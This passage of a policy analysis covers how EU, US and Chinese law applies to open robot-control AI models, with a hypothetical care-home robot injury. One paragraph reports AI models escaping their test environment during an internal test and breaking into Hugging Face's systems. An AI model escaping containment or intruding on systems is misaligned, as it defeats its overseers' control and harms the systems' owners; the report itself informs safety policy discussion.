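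But the usual test is only an indication. The Act's definition depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and Unitree's WLA-1.0 covers 64, from clearing a table to emptying rubbish, which is a much wider range than chess. A regulator might answer that nearly all of them involve moving household objects, and that a model whose success rate drops in an unfamiliar room isn't yet competent. This narrower reading seems more likely to prevail for current VLAs, but it would be hard to defend for a robot that met Wang Xingxing's 80% standard for unfamiliar places.

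Some robot models also keep enough of their original abilities to pass the usual test. Xiaomi trained Xiaomi-Robotics-0 to keep its language abilities, and LingBot-VA generates video. A developer might take such a model out of the category by removing its text or video output, without changing how the robot's arm moves. Alibaba would still be the provider of the Qwen base model. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

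### US laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Zhang notes that later retraining counts towards this total. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027.

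The four-billion-parameter base model is below California's threshold by a factor of more than 100. SB 53 also addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A fault that injured one resident in each of 60 care homes would probably not qualify.

Other states are considering stricter rules, but these also apply to advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that don't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these measures.

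A federal executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to share advanced models with the government before release. Cooley cites reports that the White House's review guidelines don't apply to open-weight models. If so, a developer of open robot models couldn't take part even if it wanted to.

Export controls are compulsory, and the Commerce Department has begun to apply them to models. In June 2026 it treated an AI model as a controlled item and claimed that giving someone access to the model was an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both steps novel and links the controls to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. US export rules have generally exempted software that anyone can download, so the department might have to change that exemption before it could control open weights.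 Stopping American exports would also not restrict access to a base model from a Chinese company such as Alibaba.

### China's approval of two robot models

On 26 June 2026 the state-backed Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center announced that Beijing's internet regulators had approved two of its models. TianHu, also called Pelican-VL, interprets camera images and plans long tasks. WoWu predicts physical events such as collisions, so a robot can change its path. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Humanoid Robot Center Secures Regulatory First with Dual Foundational AI Approvals* (2026) describes the two models as China's first approved generative AI models for physical machines.

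The review used more than 100,000 simulated test cases set in homes, factories and elder-care facilities. They covered where the training data came from, whether the models' content was acceptable, and how the models behaved in unusual situations. This testing is closer to what the care-home firm needs than anything in the EU's or California's model rules. But ChinaTechNews gives no pass rate, and simulation can't show whether a real robot will grip a frail person's arm too hard.

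The legal basis for the approval was China's Interim Measures, which cover generative AI services in general, though ChinaTechNews also presents the approval as evidence that China has safety rules tailored to robots. Özcan and colleagues found that the 2023 Measures apply to open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Regulators can hold up a service there or order changes to it, but they have no way to inspect a robot that runs a Chinese model offline in a European care home. The Beijing centre plans to sell API access and offer open-source development kits. It could cut off foreign API customers at a regulator's request.

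China could do more by restricting exports before anyone downloads the weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging system in which developers may release basic models freely, advanced models need a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in China. The Ministry of Commerce has been talking with companies including Alibaba about limiting foreign access, but Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found that officials had decided nothing by July.

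Small robot models would probably count as basic and remain available. Limits on training data could matter more for robots. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the proposals also cover training data. If that included robot recordings, foreign developers could lose access to future collections like HIW-500.

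### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. AKE's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked its model family third on several broad benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 also cost far less than its American competitors, which led US officials to reconsider how to treat Chinese open models.

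According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of copying American models through distillation. Other reports said some officials wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios noted that the United States had no detailed standards yet.

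Much of the industry objected. In a letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft organised, 235 companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Their main arguments, quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), were that outsiders can examine open models and fix their weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They also defended distillation as a normal way to improve a model. Nvidia, Meta and Amazon signed, and Google and OpenAI joined later.

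Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement that Anthropic had never supported a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei argued that banning US companies from using open-weight models would be pointless because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

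Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful models, whether or not it published them. The statement mentions drones, but as a possible use of a secret military model. The tests address secondary worries, that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models could have serious alignment problems. Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, because a capable model might help someone make a virus much faster than anyone could produce and distribute a vaccine.

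Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Closed developers do stand to gain if rules make it harder to publish competing models, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American companies from competition but denied that this had ever been the goal. The testing proposal exempts less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

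The exemption reasonably answers the charge, but its value depends on who sets the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) supports the general approach but says that AI companies shouldn't choose the threshold alone. The law firm is less sympathetic to the AI industry's complaints about distillation, given that the industry has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books.

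Mishcon de Reya also points out that keeping weights secret did not prevent a serious incident that same month. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test with weakened safeguards, some of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The defenders had to use commercial models that restricted the cybersecurity capabilities they needed. Hugging Face distributes many open robot models, so its security also matters to robot owners.

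### What the proposals would do for robots

A ban on Chinese weights would disrupt the robot industry more than its supporters may expect. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 is an American model built on Qwen, a Chinese model, so officials would have to decide whether it counted as Chinese. An American version of the care-home firm would need a model with another base, such as the one from Hugging Face that Verapulse used.

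Chip controls work better against very large models than small ones. Mishcon de Reya favours them because chips are scarce and traceable, while software costs almost nothing to copy. But robot models need relatively few chips. The Commission's other formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, top speed and average utilisation. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second. By that formula, 1,000 H100s running at half that speed could train the four-billion-parameter base in about 20 days. Fine-tuning takes only a gaming card, and gaming cards are too common to control.

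A crackdown on distillation might slow progress on open planners, because their developers can train them on the answers of proprietary models. It would have less effect on physical skills, which robots can learn from recordings of people that robot makers collect without access to an American model.

Among Amodei's proposals, the compulsory tests are the most useful for robots, but they would need two changes. The first is to add physical tasks, because a model can pass tests for cyber and biological risks and still have a robot place a power bank on a cooktop. Alignment tests could cover this, but only if testers gave the model control of a robot, since Sun and colleagues found that models that refuse a request in text seldom refuse it when controlling a robot arm. Such tests would be practical for a planner the size of Kimi K3, which would probably be large enough to fall under the rules.

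The second change is to base the threshold for robot models on how reliably a model completes physical tasks in unfamiliar places, whatever its size. A test requirement for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ operations would miss nearly every open VLA. Lowering the threshold to $10^{23}$ would include the Qwen base, but also a great many chatbots and coding assistants that never control a robot. Small developers would need help paying for the tests, since a series on real robots could cost far more than the $10 of electricity used to train Verapulse's model. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and most of the open robot models discussed here come from China.

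Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the evidence about a model's safety determines how openly its developer may release it. They object that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Google and Unitree already differ in this way over their VLAs.

Assigning a tier to a robot model would be difficult, because the same weights might control a table-top arm that can barely lift a cup or a humanoid that can knock someone over. A developer could test its model on a few common robots and publish the results with the weights, but it could not test the altered version that a university laboratory later uploads, or know that a firm will run that version on a G1 in a room full of people who use walking frames.

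## Product-safety and liability law when the owner installs the model

Product-safety law applies to the finished machine, whatever model controls it, so it covers the care home's robot even where AI law applies only to the model's developer. But it assumes that one manufacturer designs, tests and sells the finished machine. Unitree designed the G1, other people trained the model, and only the small firm that combined the two could have tested the result.

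Several EU laws that affect the firm are changing at about the same time.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers of connected products must report security flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| After 8 December 2026 | Products that first reach the EU market come under a new liability directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive |
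| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | The other main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation |

### When the firm becomes the manufacturer

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), puts most duties on the manufacturer. Before anyone uses the machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, reduce them, write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. An importer must check that a foreign manufacturer has done all this.

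Unitree is the manufacturer of the G1 as it leaves the factory. It could hardly avoid that role by calling the robot unfinished, because the Regulation treats a machine as complete even if the only thing missing is the software for the maker's intended application. The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a mass-produced humanoid used to tidy bedrooms is unlikely to qualify.

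If the firm sells the robot to the care home under its own brand, the firm becomes the manufacturer. If it keeps the robot and sells a tidying service, its position depends on whether installing the model was a "substantial modification". The change can be purely digital, but Unitree must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. That hazard or risk must also require either guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety controls, or measures to keep the robot stable or strong enough.

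Unitree publishes models for the G1, so it clearly expects owners to install software. It may not have expected the robot to reach across a frail person in bed, and its instructions would be important evidence of what it did expect. If the installing firm's risk assessment finds that the robot needs a laser scanner to stop it when a resident comes close, connecting the scanner to the safety controls would probably make the modification substantial. If the G1's built-in force limits were already low enough, installing the same model might not count as a substantial modification. A firm that skips the risk assessment could become a manufacturer without realising it.

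As manufacturer, the firm would have to declare that the robot meets the Regulation's requirements. It would need to know how Unitree's motors and built-in safety software work, but the Regulation requires Unitree to show its technical documentation to the authorities, not to customers. A small firm should therefore ask for this information before buying the robot.

Someone who substantially modifies their own robot for private use does not become its manufacturer, but the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a machine for their own use, with no exception for amateurs. Read literally, the rules require a manufacturer's paperwork from a hobbyist who assembles an SO-101 arm from parts, but not from one who installs a new model on a G1.

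### Learning systems with a safety function

The Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, including such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. A learned vision system that detects residents and stops the arm might require this assessment, but a VLA that folds towels doesn't, because it has no safety function.

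The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that learns while the robot works would surely qualify. Downloaded weights normally stay the same until someone replaces them, so the firm could argue that its model doesn't evolve. That argument would be harder to make if the firm retrained the model on corrections every week.

This rule could discourage the firm from adding a learned safety system, because adding one would require the independent assessment. The firm would still have to make the robot safe, and the cheapest lawful way may be to buy a conventional laser scanner that its own manufacturer has already certified.

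Other requirements are hard to apply to general-purpose robots. A self-evolving machine designed to operate with some autonomy must not act outside its "defined task and movement space". Unitree's WLA-1.0 covers 64 tasks, so the firm would have to choose a few, such as collecting laundry in rooms 1 to 12, and block the rest with ordinary software. The emergency stop must also work without creating additional risks, so simply cutting a humanoid's power might break the rules. The Regulation allows the stop button to trigger protective movements, such as kneeling.

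### The AI Act's high-risk rules for machines

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) sets out two conditions that make an AI system in a product high-risk under the AI Act. The system must be a safety component or itself a product under listed EU laws, and those laws must require an independent assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where almost none of the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the provisions it has to carry over, including those on risk management, human oversight, logs and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect of these requirements will depend on how the Commission words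 them. From January 2027 the firm may therefore have to follow the general machinery rules for about 18 months before the specific AI rules arrive.

It is also unclear whether a VLA would count as a safety component. Under the amending regulation's preamble, systems meant only for automation or convenience do not have a safety function, which suggests that a towel-folding model is not a safety component. But the new definition also includes any component whose malfunction endangers people, and a VLA that moves a heavy arm fits that description. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition as separate from those in product laws. The same model could be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, which requires a safety component to be designed or intended for a safety function.

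Even if the VLA counted, this route would make it high-risk only if machinery law required an independent assessment. The Act's other route covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The list includes reading residents' emotions from their faces but not making beds.

### Cybersecurity and free software

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products that connect to other devices or networks. If attackers started using a flaw like UniPwn against G1s sold in the EU, Unitree would have to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of it. From December 2027, manufacturers must also design new products securely and repair flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

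The Act exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. A university laboratory that shares a fine-tuned model for free would probably have no duties. If a firm builds that model into a robot and sells it, the firm must take due care to check the component, including for security flaws. But the Act covers only products supplied to the market, so a firm that keeps its modified robot and sells only a tidying service may have no duties under this law, although the firm could still be a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation.

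### Safety standards for legged robots

The Machinery Regulation sets broad goals, and technical standards explain how to meet them. If the EU has officially listed a standard, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

| Standard | Machines covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, two parts | Industrial robots and their installation | Current edition published in 2025 |
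| ISO/TS 15066 | Industrial robots working beside people | Published in 2016 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including personal-care robots | 2014 edition published, new edition awaiting final approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Unpublished |

The last two entries are current as of September 2026, when Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide for the French trade publication Robot Magazine. The guide covers five ISO texts intended for humanoids and legged robots, and reports that none was yet available in final form. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition of ISO 13482, but the guide indicates that this edition had not yet been published.

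Publishing ISO 25785-1 would not solve the care-home firm's problem, because that standard covers industrial robots. The new ISO 13482 is a closer fit, since the applicable standard depends on what the robot does as well as how it is built. Until a suitable standard exists, the firm must devise its own tests and persuade an authority that they are good enough.

Standards for established robots also leave a gap. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) criticizes ISO 10218 for still mainly addressing robots with pre-programmed movements. The standard can help an engineer choose a stopping distance, as with the separation formula, but it doesn't specify how many bedrooms a VLA should pass tests in before it may work in a new one.

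### A broken arm in room 12

Suppose the firm buys a newly imported G1 in February 2027. In March, while picking up a towel, the robot grips a resident's forearm and breaks it. The resident could claim under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), once it is part of national law. If the robot had reached the EU market on or before 8 December 2026, the older 1985 rules would normally apply.

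Under the new directive, the resident must prove that a product was defective, that there was an injury, and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court must consider the needs of the intended users, so a grip that is acceptable for factory workers may be defective in a care home.

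| Possible defendant | Basis of the claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | It modified the robot, or was careless | It may have little money |
| Unitree | It made the robot | The fault may lie in the model |
| The importer | It brought the robot into the EU | The same as for Unitree |
| The laboratory | It made a defective software component | Its free model may be exempt |
| The base model's developer | It made the original software | The fault may have come from fine-tuning |
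| The care home | It failed to protect the resident | The resident must usually prove carelessness |

The directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably cover the laboratory. It might not cover Unitree's January model, whose licence forbids commercial use, because the directive's preamble, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, describes open-source software as free to use, modify and redistribute. Supplying software in exchange for personal data rather than money can also count as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals. A developer that asks for contact details before a download, as Leju Robotics does, could therefore weaken its claim to the exemption if it uses the details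 for business.

Unitree is liable for defects in the robot it sold and in components that others add with its authorisation or consent. Under the directive's preamble, merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent. A resident's lawyer might still argue that Unitree consented by publishing programming tools and household models. That argument would be stronger if the firm had installed Unitree's own VLA, and weak if it had used the laboratory's.

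The firm would be liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot and then supplied it to others or put it into service. The firm has supplied the robot if it leaves it at the care home for the staff to use. If an employee brings the robot each morning and takes it away at night, the firm could argue that it supplied only a service. It could also argue that it did not put the robot "into service", because the directive reserves that term for products that nobody has placed on the market before. A court could answer that the modification created a new product, but the directive's wording is open to dispute.

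If several parties are liable, the resident can recover the whole sum from any of them. No contract can take away that right, including the one the firm accepted when it bought the robot. If the firm has gone bankrupt and nobody else is liable, the directive allows but doesn't require governments to set up compensation schemes.

The resident could also sue the firm or the care home for negligence or breach of contract under national law. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) notes that other claims remain available alongside product liability. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. The care home would be in a weak position if it had never asked for a risk assessment, or had left the robot alone with residents after a near miss.

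### Proving a defect without logs

The law doesn't clearly require the most useful record, the model's inputs and commands just before the accident. For self-evolving machines, the Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year. Records of new versions of safety software must be kept for five years. A VLA without a safety function may produce neither kind of record. The Regulation also limits the use of these records to proving conformity to the authorities, so the firm might object to giving them to the resident.

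A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant may try to prove otherwise. This works well against a firm that hides its logs, but less well against one that never kept any and so has nothing to disclose.

The resident has two better options. The court must also presume a defect if the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and a robot closing its hand on someone's arm instead of a towel looks like one. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the resident need only show that a defect or its causal link to the injury is likely. Both rules help most against the manufacturer of the finished robot. They don't establish whether the fault was in Unitree's hand controller, the laboratory's fine-tuning or the firm's camera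 settings.

Some evidence would survive anyway. Doctors can describe the fracture, staff can say what they saw, and the robot's computer should still hold the weights. Experts could run those weights in a copy of the room with a dummy arm. They couldn't replay the accident exactly, because they would lack the camera images and because a flow-matching model starts from random noise. But if the hand closed on the dummy arm in 6 of 200 trials, a court would have good reason to find the robot unsafe. Unitree might also have useful readings, because the G1 sends data to outside servers.

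Perlo and colleagues want future standards to require a "black box" that preserves sensor data and, if possible, the robot's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. They also call EU law contradictory because the Machinery Regulation requires one year of storage and the AI Act at least six months. Keeping records for a year would satisfy both, so the larger problem is which records the rules cover. A recorder in a bedroom would also create footage that someone could steal. The recorder could limit this risk by overwriting its data every few minutes unless the robot detected a hard contact or someone pressed the stop button.

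### The same accident in the United States

US federal law doesn't generally require a manufacturer to certify a robot's safety before selling it, so regulation relies more on action after the sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of consumer products that pose a substantial hazard, and companies must promptly report such hazards. A small humanoid that anyone can order for the home probably counts as a consumer product, but a robot customarily sold only to laboratories may not. A recall could lead Unitree to repair or replace its robots.

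Workplace law protects the care home's staff more directly than its residents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no specific standard for robots, but employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An injured care worker would usually receive workers' compensation instead of suing the employer, but could still sue Unitree or the firm. Nursing homes that take part in the federal Medicare or Medicaid programmes must also protect residents by keeping accident hazards to a minimum and providing adequate supervision.

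A resident suing for negligence must prove that the firm or the home failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. If there are no logs, a court can sometimes infer carelessness from an accident that doesn't normally happen without it. That inference is easier to draw if one party had control of the robot than if the model, the hands and the instructions all came from different parties.

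Most states also hold commercial sellers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Calling the G1 a development platform would not protect Unitree if the robot's built-in force limiter failed. If the G1 worked as designed and the firm's model sent it the wrong command, Unitree could rely on a common rule that component suppliers are generally liable only if the component itself was defective, or if they took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and their doing so made the product defective. Unitree could still face a claim for inadequate warnings, and videos of a G1 doing housework would make it harder for the company to argue that care work was unforeseeable.

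The law is less settled on whether a model is a product at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but that company ran a commercial service. A university that only gave away a model file would be harder to hold liable. In both the US and the EU, the firm is the easiest defendant to identify but may be the least able to pay.

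### The anonymous hobbyist

Suppose a hobbyist has installed the same model on a second-hand G1, and the robot breaks a visitor's arm. The EU's Product Liability Directive would probably not help the visitor sue the hobbyist, because it covers only people who commercially supply products or put them into service. The Machinery Regulation also exempts the hobbyist from a manufacturer's duties. In both the EU and the US, the visitor would normally have to prove that the hobbyist was negligent.

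A good case against the hobbyist is worth little if the hobbyist has no money. Some household policies cover accidental injury to visitors, but an insurer may dispute a claim involving a modified humanoid, and insurers generally don't pay for deliberate harm. If the robot hurts a stranger in a park and its owner runs away, there may be nobody to sue. Unitree is liable only for defects in its own robot or in parts within its control, and the laboratory's model may be exempt. Liability law encourages Unitree to be careful because the company can lose its business, but the law has much less influence on an unidentified owner with little to lose.

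### Certifying the robot

Perlo and colleagues reviewed US, EU and UK policy and found that the most developed rules were for vehicles, drones and traditional robots. They propose that governments require AI-controlled robots to pass safety tests before public use, with stricter tests for riskier uses. The robots would also need documentation of their training, intended surroundings and safety measures.

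In the care home, it is hard to decide what to certify. A certificate for the G1 doesn't cover the laboratory's model, and a certificate for the model doesn't cover the firm's new cameras. Certifying the combination would be more informative, but each round of fine-tuning could make the certificate out of date. Laboratory test results may also be a poor guide to performance in the care home. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report that a robot model with 95% accuracy in the laboratory often drops to 60% in the field.

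A more practical scheme would test the parts that rarely change separately from those that change often. An independent body could certify the G1's force limits, speed limits and stopping behaviour once, whichever model it runs. The firm would then test each new set of weights in the care home and keep the results. A small firm could afford this, and it would catch many ordinary faults, though it would not stop a hobbyist who ignored the rules.

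### Naming a responsible party

Perlo and colleagues also want clearer liability, and describe two approaches from road traffic. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated car, a role similar to owner, is strictly liable for injuries. In the UK, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, is legally responsible while the car drives itself.

A keeper rule would help the resident in room 12, who could claim from the firm without proving a defect or carelessness. Perlo and colleagues object that the rule oversimplifies the relationship between manufacturer, software updater, operator and owner. That objection matters less to the resident if the keeper can recover money from the others later, but the firm would struggle to recover anything from an exempt laboratory. The British approach would require someone to accept responsibility before the robot started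 work. Unitree would be unwise to accept responsibility for weights it had never seen, so the firm would have to accept it instead.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, proposes a different principle in *Responsibility follows control*. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences, and a bar may be liable for serving someone who is already drunk. Governments would block a model's release only if the model made a catastrophe much easier to cause and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

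This principle fits the case of the broken arm fairly well. The firm chose the room, the force limits and the amount of supervision, so it would bear most of the responsibility. The laboratory would be responsible for hiding a known fault, and the care home for ignoring a near miss. The principle is harder to apply to a fault that nobody could see. The firm decided whether to install the weights but couldn't inspect them for a rare dangerous movement. The laboratory controlled the training, but it may not have known the model would be used in care homes. The principle also doesn't ensure that whoever had control can pay damages.

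### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that victims are paid. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's later proposal did not include an insurance requirement. Drivers already need insurance throughout the EU, and each member state has a body that compensates victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles.

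An insurer would have to estimate how often the robot hurts someone. With the accident figures used earlier, 99.99% reliability would mean about 0.37 injuries a year. If an average claim cost €20,000, the insurer would need about €7,300 a year for claims alone, compared with about €730 at 99.999% reliability. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an insurer could charge a firm less for using slower arms, better sensors or well-tested weights.

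Insurers currently have little data for setting such a price. According to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, a critical barrier to insurance is the lack of an international liability framework for robots that keep learning. The care-home robot is easier to insure in one respect, because its weights stay fixed between updates. An insurer could approve a particular version and require the firm to report any change, keep accident recordings and pay part of each claim itself.

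Insurance could also compensate the visitor whom the hobbyist's robot injured, but only if the hobbyist bought a policy or a common fund covered uninsured robots. A small charge on every robot sold could pay for the fund. Careful owners would then subsidise careless ones, as they do with cars, but an injured person could receive compensation even if nobody found the robot's owner.

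## Import bans, robot identity codes and the example of drones

Robots, unlike model weights, come out of factories and pass through customs, so a government could put a small charge on every robot sold, refuse to admit certain robots, or require each one to carry an identity code. The United States began refusing new foreign robot models in July 2026, and China proposed compulsory identity codes in December. Both measures apply to the machine, so they remain in force when an owner downloads a new language model.

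### How the US listing works

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio equipment in the United States, including almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider too risky, and it can change the list only when those agencies direct it to. On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding about foreign-made robots. The FCC's public notice (2026) quotes the agencies' concerns that hostile parties could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies also considered reliance on foreign suppliers a risk to the economy.

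The FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list the next day. Companies need an FCC equipment authorisation before they can import, market or sell most electronic devices, and the FCC won't authorise anything on the list. Every applicant must certify that its product isn't on the list. A company that sells a robot without authorisation can be fined and have the robot seized, and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* adds that wilful violations can lead to criminal prosecution.

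According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a covered robot is a mobile machine that can move or navigate on the ground and operate at a distance from a person. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. The definition counts model weights as software, whether they run on the robot or elsewhere.

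| Foreign-made item | Does the listing block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New humanoid or robot dog | Yes | It meets every part of the definition |
| New robot vacuum over 4.4 pounds | Yes | The definition includes household robots |
| Robot model authorised before 28 July 2026 | No | The FCC refuses only new authorisations |
| Fixed industrial arm | No | The definition excludes it |
| SO-101 table-top arm | Probably not | It doesn't move along the ground |
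| Motor or battery sold separately | No | The listing doesn't cover robot parts |
| Downloaded weights | No | A file needs no equipment authorisation |

Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggests the FCC may have included vacuums by accident. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* disagrees, because the agencies based their finding partly on the Romo vacuum flaw.

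Although the definition mentions model weights, their origin doesn't affect whether the listing covers a robot. The listing covers a new Chinese-made humanoid running Google's model, but not an American-made one running Alibaba's Qwen.

The FCC's general rules also let hobbyists build up to five devices for personal use without authorisation, provided they don't sell them or make them from a kit. Someone who prints a robot's frame and buys the motors separately could therefore put an SO-101 arm on wheels without asking the FCC, but the same robot imported ready-made would need FCC authorisation.

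### What counts as an American robot

The listing covers robots from every foreign country, including US allies. A robot counts as American only if a company manufactures it in the United States and it passes this test, which comes from the rules on federal purchasing:

$$\frac{\text{cost of domestic components}}{\text{cost of all components}}>0.65$$

The minimum domestic share of component costs rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose a humanoid's components cost $10,000, including $3,000 for imported motors and gears. Its domestic share is 70%, so a company could sell the robot as American in 2028, but the same design would fail the test in 2029. Components of unknown origin generally count as foreign, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

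This test may have a large gap. Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster both note that federal rules generally waive the component requirement for products sold off the shelf, so a company might import nearly all of a humanoid's parts, assemble them in Ohio and still pass. But the purchasing rules define an off-the-shelf product as one that already sells in substantial quantities, and a new robot can't be sold until the FCC authorises it. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) warns that a robot assembled in the United States from foreign parts could still count as foreign.

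A foreign manufacturer can instead ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for a "conditional approval". The manufacturer must apply by 1 January 2028, identify the origin of every component and of the software, and present a plan for moving production to the United States. Because the application covers software, the model's origin could affect the decision. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

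American robot companies disagree about whether the listing helps them. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* reports that US manufacturers had lobbied for action against cheap Chinese humanoids, but that many also buy foreign parts. *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions* (Demaitre, 2026) reports an even split in a survey by MassRobotics, a Boston robotics organisation. Six of the 14 companies surveyed expected to benefit, six expected harm and two expected no effect, based on the percentages in Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). Companies that already manufactured in the United States tended to favour the listing.

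### Robots already on the market

Americans can keep using the robots they own, and dealers can import more units of any model that the FCC authorised before the listing. According to an FCC fact sheet, the listing also doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies. IDC (2026), a market research firm, therefore calls the rule "more of a chokepoint than a wall". An American firm like the care-home firm could still buy a G1 if Unitree had obtained authorisation before the listing. It would need to check the exact version, because authorisation for the original G1 doesn't necessarily extend to the G1+.

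This could change. Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List* describes an October 2025 order that lets the FCC stop imports of equipment it has already authorised. The FCC has since proposed doing so for some "military-grade" drones, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The listing nearly prevented manufacturers from repairing older robots. Under rules that took effect in December 2025, a company can't use the FCC's usual procedure to modify a listed device after authorisation, even to fix a security flaw. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived this restriction for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. Sidley explains that the waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029 and excludes hardware changes. Unitree could therefore send American G1s a fix for a Bluetooth flaw, but it couldn't use the waiver to put a safer Bluetooth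 chip in new units. If the waiver ended while these robots were still in use, a rule intended to improve security would stop the manufacturer from fixing their flaws.

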